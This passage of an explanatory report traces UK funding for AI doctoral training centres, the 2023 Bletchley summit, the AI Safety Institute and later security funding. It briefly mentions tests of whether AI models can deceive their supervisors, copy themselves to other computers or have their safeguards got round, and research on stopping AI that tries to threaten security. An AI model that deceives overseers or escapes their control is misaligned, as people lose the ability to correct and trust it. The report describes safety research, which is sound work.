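In May, UKRI invited a full bid for a successor centre, Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI), from a team led by Elizabeth Black, the director of the existing centre. The team planned to teach symbolic and data-driven AI together, so that graduates could build hybrid systems with some of the strengths of each. This addressed the most obvious criticism of the existing centre, that nearly all the recent progress in AI had come from systems that learn from data. It is unclear whether the team submitted the full bid, and UKRI does not seem to have explained the outcome.

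King's College London still uses the name in its King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which it presents as building on the earlier centre. Supervisors come from informatics, digital humanities and law, and projects range from methods for certifying that an AI system is safe to the effects of AI on work. Imperial no longer appears as a partner, and King's does not state how many places there are.

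The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (December 2023) described SAINTS as the only doctoral programme in the country that was both multidisciplinary and devoted entirely to AI safety. King's and Imperial had been training students in safe AI since 2019, so the claim depends heavily on "multidisciplinary". It is fair to the extent that York admits lawyers and sociologists to do research in their own subjects, whereas their centre in London required research on symbolic AI.

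### Students and results so far

The new centres opened on schedule. York's centre, SAINTS, took its first students in September 2024 and planned a second cohort for September 2025. Applications for 2026 entry have closed, so a third cohort should now have started, and York planned to open its next competition in November or December 2026. The University of York's *Applicant FAQs* gives an intake of about twelve students a year, so SAINTS should have around 36 of its planned 60. The UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems, at Manchester and Cambridge, invited applications for a cohort starting in September 2025. Its students spend the first year on taught courses in machine learning, so even the earliest have had little time for research.

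Donelan's estimate of about 900 students looks optimistic compared with four centres' plans. York and Lincoln each planned for 60, Edinburgh's language centre for more than 50, and Surrey for more than 80, according to the University of Surrey's *Ministerial visit marks launch of transformative AI training programme*. That averages a little over 62 a centre, or about 750 across all twelve, whereas Donelan's estimate requires 75 a centre. The total could be higher than 750, because two of the four figures are minimums and the other eight centres may be larger. Lincoln expected industry and the universities to pay for 20 of its 60 students, the same one-third share that outside money accounts for in Donelan's estimate.

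UKRI has better numbers from its annual monitoring survey, in which it asked the twelve centres for details of applications, interviews and recruitment in 2024 to 2025, with answers due by 20 January 2026. It does not appear to have published the results. The survey counts all full members of a cohort, whoever funds them, and separately covers "aligned" students, who are attached to a centre but don't belong to a cohort. Any future total will depend partly on whether UKRI includes aligned students.

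Full-time doctoral students who started in 2024 are due to finish in 2028 at the earliest, and York allows part-time students eight years. The results so far are mostly papers, such as the ones on railways and safety cases. The first-round centres are further ahead and still active. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Student News* describes Shuyin Ouyang's research on how AI systems that write software can reuse existing code without serious mistakes. Bath's centre in responsible AI, ART-AI, published an annual report for 2025 to 2026 and held a workshop on AI and sustainability in October 2026, three years after it took its last students.

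## How far did the round serve the summit's safety agenda?

Ministers named the twelve centres on the eve of a summit about the dangers of AI, but they talked mainly about its benefits. DSIT and UKRI published slightly different versions of a statement by Michelle Donelan. In DSIT's press release, she said Britain was at the front of a global race to turn AI's "enormous potential" into a better quality of life and higher productivity, and that the government was "moving further and faster" to put AI to work. In UKRI's notice, the potential was "awesome" and the government was "taking the first steps", so UKRI may have used an earlier draft. Both versions mention safety once, at the end of the first sentence: "all while ensuring this technology works safely, ethically and responsibly".

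DSIT tied the centres to safety more closely elsewhere in the press release, arguing that Britain needed top researchers to drive progress in "crucial areas like AI safety" and promising that every student would receive training in safe AI. The specialisms it mentioned alongside that promise were healthcare, new treatments and productivity in the NHS. Neither DSIT nor UKRI explained what any of the twelve centres would contribute to the summit's work.

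Paul Scully, DSIT's minister for technology and the digital economy, visited Surrey on the day of the announcement, where the centre works on making digital media accessible. In a statement published by the University of Surrey, he said that "safe, responsible AI innovation" would benefit the whole economy and called the creative industries "the perfect example". He treated safety much as Donelan did, as a condition for using AI more widely.

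The prime minister had arranged the policy in the same way five days earlier. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) set out a three-part plan: a government institute to test AI models, the summit itself, and measures to spread the benefits of AI. He put skills and visas in the third part, along with supercomputers, and did not mention doctoral training. Under this plan, the October package belonged with the measures to spread AI's benefits.

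### The competition came before the summit

The dates show that ministers did not create the centres for the summit. UKRI took its seven priority areas from its own earlier report on how AI could change research and industry, and published them before the call opened in November 2022. At that time, UKRI was waiting for approval from the Treasury and the business department, DSIT's predecessor. The day after the call opened, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much to put AI safety on the political agenda.

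Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. By then UKRI had invited the 32 teams to submit full bids. The teams had five more weeks to finish, but UKRI accepted only changes that improved a proposal and kept it within its original scope. A team planning a centre in farming or media could not have turned it into a centre for frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

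The final decisions are harder to judge. The interviews took place six weeks before the summit, and UKRI then weighed the balance of subjects, so it could have favoured safety. The results give little sign that it did. York's safety centre won funding. The team behind London's existing centre in safe and trusted AI did not get a successor, but it may never have submitted a full bid.

The summit affected the announcement. UKRI had promised results in autumn 2023, which left DSIT free to choose a day when the world's press was writing about AI in Britain. The government had already combined summit news with student funding in June, when Sunak announced the summit and promised to increase the number of Marshall scholarships, which bring American postgraduates to Britain, by a quarter to 50 a year and to fund five more Fulbright awards a year.

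### Two meanings of AI safety

The summit concentrated on two risks from frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone uses a model to help carry out, for example, a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control means that an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. The organisers left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy because they wanted to avoid repeating others' work, not because they considered these problems minor.

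At the summit, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that companies building such models had an especially strong responsibility to test them. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but made no commitment to train the researchers.

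The other main British result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a £100 million government taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three jobs for it: testing advanced models, doing research on safety, and sharing information with governments, companies and the public. The early tests were to check whether a model could help a criminal or a weapon-maker, whether a determined user could get round its safeguards, and whether it could deceive the people supervising it or copy itself to other computers. The institute also planned to study effects on society, including bias and loss of privacy.

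UKRI's requirement for the doctoral centres was much more general. Each team had to attach a plan of no more than one side of A4 for teaching its students about responsible AI. UKRI suggested covering fairness, inclusivity, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability. It also required training in responsible innovation, or thinking about the wider effects of one's research, and asked centres to consider the legal, ethical and economic consequences of AI before anyone deploys it.

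Fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, four of UKRI's six subjects, also appear in the Bletchley Declaration. They come up in a passage about AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment and justice, but the countries' joint agenda at the end covers only frontier AI. The round and the Declaration therefore overlap most on problems that the summit left mainly to others.

UKRI's list of six includes neither misuse nor loss of control, the summit's two risks. Reliability comes closest, but a model that reliably gives correct answers about how to make a pathogen more infectious is easier to misuse. The list was only a set of examples, so centres were free to add both risks. At York, Shaun Feakins's safety case covers a version of each.

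No winning centre took defence and security as its main subject, though this priority area was also close to the summit's concerns. Its description included AI that finds and repairs software weaknesses, which would help against cyber attacks.

How much of the round counts as safety work depends on the definition. The government's introduction to the summit acknowledged that AI safety had no agreed meaning and proposed a very wide one: preventing and reducing any harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic. That definition covers robots that are safe to have in a kitchen and software that treats patients fairly, and the summit's two risks are a small part of it. DSIT's promise that every student would learn about safe AI is accurate under this definition, but people who read it just before the summit could easily have thought it referred to those two risks.

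### Did policy lean too far towards safety?

Two weeks before the announcement, Wendy Hall, whose review had led to the first round, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had become too absorbed in the summit (*Large language models*, 2023). She could not say whether Britain still had a working AI strategy. The government had closed the AI Council, an advisory body she sat on, and she had heard that officials in the Office for AI were mostly busy organising the summit. She thought that by concentrating on one aspect of AI, Britain was "slipping on the other things", such as skills and companies' use of AI.

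Hall made an exception for UKRI, which she said was still funding good research and doctoral centres. She called this "a continuation of the strategy", meaning the national AI strategy of 2021. She was not a neutral witness, because she had helped develop that strategy and worked at Southampton, which had bid for a centre. But the dates support her on this point, and the call cites the strategy as part of its background.

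Hall objected to the balance of policy but did not want to stop the safety work. When the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether the taskforce should have a broader purpose, Hall said that would be "the wrong thing to do". She wanted a separate council to watch over the rest of AI policy. Unlike the summit's organisers, she thought regulating face recognition, a mature technology already in use, mattered more than managing the risks of generative AI.

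The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a similar conclusion in its report on large language models, which DSIT publicly rejected in early February 2024. The committee found that the government had focused too narrowly on the most extreme safety issues and neglected opportunities, and Stowell repeated this when Donelan appeared before the committee a few days later. The committee also wanted more attention to near-term risks.

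Donelan answered that safety and opportunity were "two sides of the same coin". She argued that if people became afraid of AI, they would refuse to use it and businesses and public services would lose the benefits, so controlling the risks was a way to win public trust. She pointed out that the summit had included a session on AI for good, and that the government had announced money for AI in schools and £100 million for AI in healthcare.

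This explains why a government would want both, but not how it should divide its staff and money between them, which was the concern of the committee's witnesses. Jeremy Silver, head of Digital Catapult, which helps companies adopt new technology, had told the committee in October that officials who dealt with his organisation had left their usual work to help with the summit. Stowell gave the taskforce as another example. In March 2023 the government had presented it as a way to build Britain's own AI capability, but by the autumn ministers were talking mainly about safety. The government's paper on the AI Safety Institute supports her point. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and testing, while DSIT took back the work on British capability and on uses of AI in public services. Donelan described this as a slight change in the "machinery of government".

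Hall's account, that the older policy continued at UKRI while a newer one developed in DSIT, fits the doctoral centres better than Donelan's. The centres received £117 million, more than the taskforce's initial £100 million, and most of them apply AI to useful problems, which seems to support Donelan. But the government had planned that spending in 2022, before it turned its attention to frontier AI, so it is poor evidence of what ministers cared about most in late 2023.

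### Can general AI training supply safety researchers?

The round arguably serves the safety agenda indirectly. Someone who learns to build and test AI systems in medicine or robotics can later use the same skills on frontier models, and the AI Safety Institute needed such people quickly. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* that DSIT had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. One of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist, so a doctorate in AI safety is not the only way into the field.

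The institute did that hiring before any of the twelve centres had a student. The centres' first students will not graduate until about 2028, and frontier AI will have changed a great deal by then. The government did not present the centres as a source of recruits either. In its paper on the institute, it called talent "a key input", promised partnerships with leading academics, and named two research programmes in responsible AI whose work the institute would use, but it did not mention doctoral training.

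The first round offers a better test, because its earliest students began four-year doctorates in 2019 and were due to finish in 2023, just as the institute began to recruit. If a good number of them went to the institute, or to safety teams at AI companies, DSIT's argument about "crucial areas like AI safety" would look much stronger. The test would also have to compare them with students who took ordinary PhDs at the same time, since some first-round students would have gone into safety from any computer science department.

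The subject of the doctorate may matter too. London's centre in safe and trusted AI taught mainly symbolic methods, whereas the institute tests models that learn from data. A graduate of that centre would bring useful habits, such as stating exactly what a system must never do, but might have to learn much of the technical work from scratch.

### Who pays for frontier safety research now?

The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now funds outside research as well as doing its own. Its largest known scheme for universities and other researchers is the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025 for work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. The institute says the first round gave more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. UKRI spends roughly that much on two or three students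 at the twelve centres.

The fund is much closer to the summit's agenda than the doctoral centres are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work either on stopping an AI system from doing something that threatens public security, even if it tries, or on designing systems that would not try. Both problems concern loss of control. The institute expected to take new applications from summer 2026.

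UKRI is one of the Alignment Project's backers, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities and public bodies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. UKRI therefore funds frontier safety research as well as the doctoral centres, but through a separate scheme that typically gives projects £50,000 to £1 million each. It is unclear whether a project may use its grant to support a doctoral student. Even if it may, the student would lack a centre's shared courses and yearly cohort unless the university had a suitable centre to attach them to.

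The government went much further in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combines protection from AI threats with support for British AI companies, as ministers had combined safety and opportunity three years earlier. This time security received most of the money. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), of about £600 million, £100 million will go to a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, £65 million to countermeasures against pathogens and £130 million to cyber defence. Biotechnology and cybersecurity were the fields that had most worried the countries at Bletchley.

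The AI Security Institute will receive an extra £120 million, slightly more than UKRI awarded to all twelve doctoral centres over eight and a half years. Part of the package could reach PhD students indirectly, for instance through the £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts. But Reuters lists no money specifically for doctoral places, and the only item clearly meant for training is an £18 million academy for chip designers.
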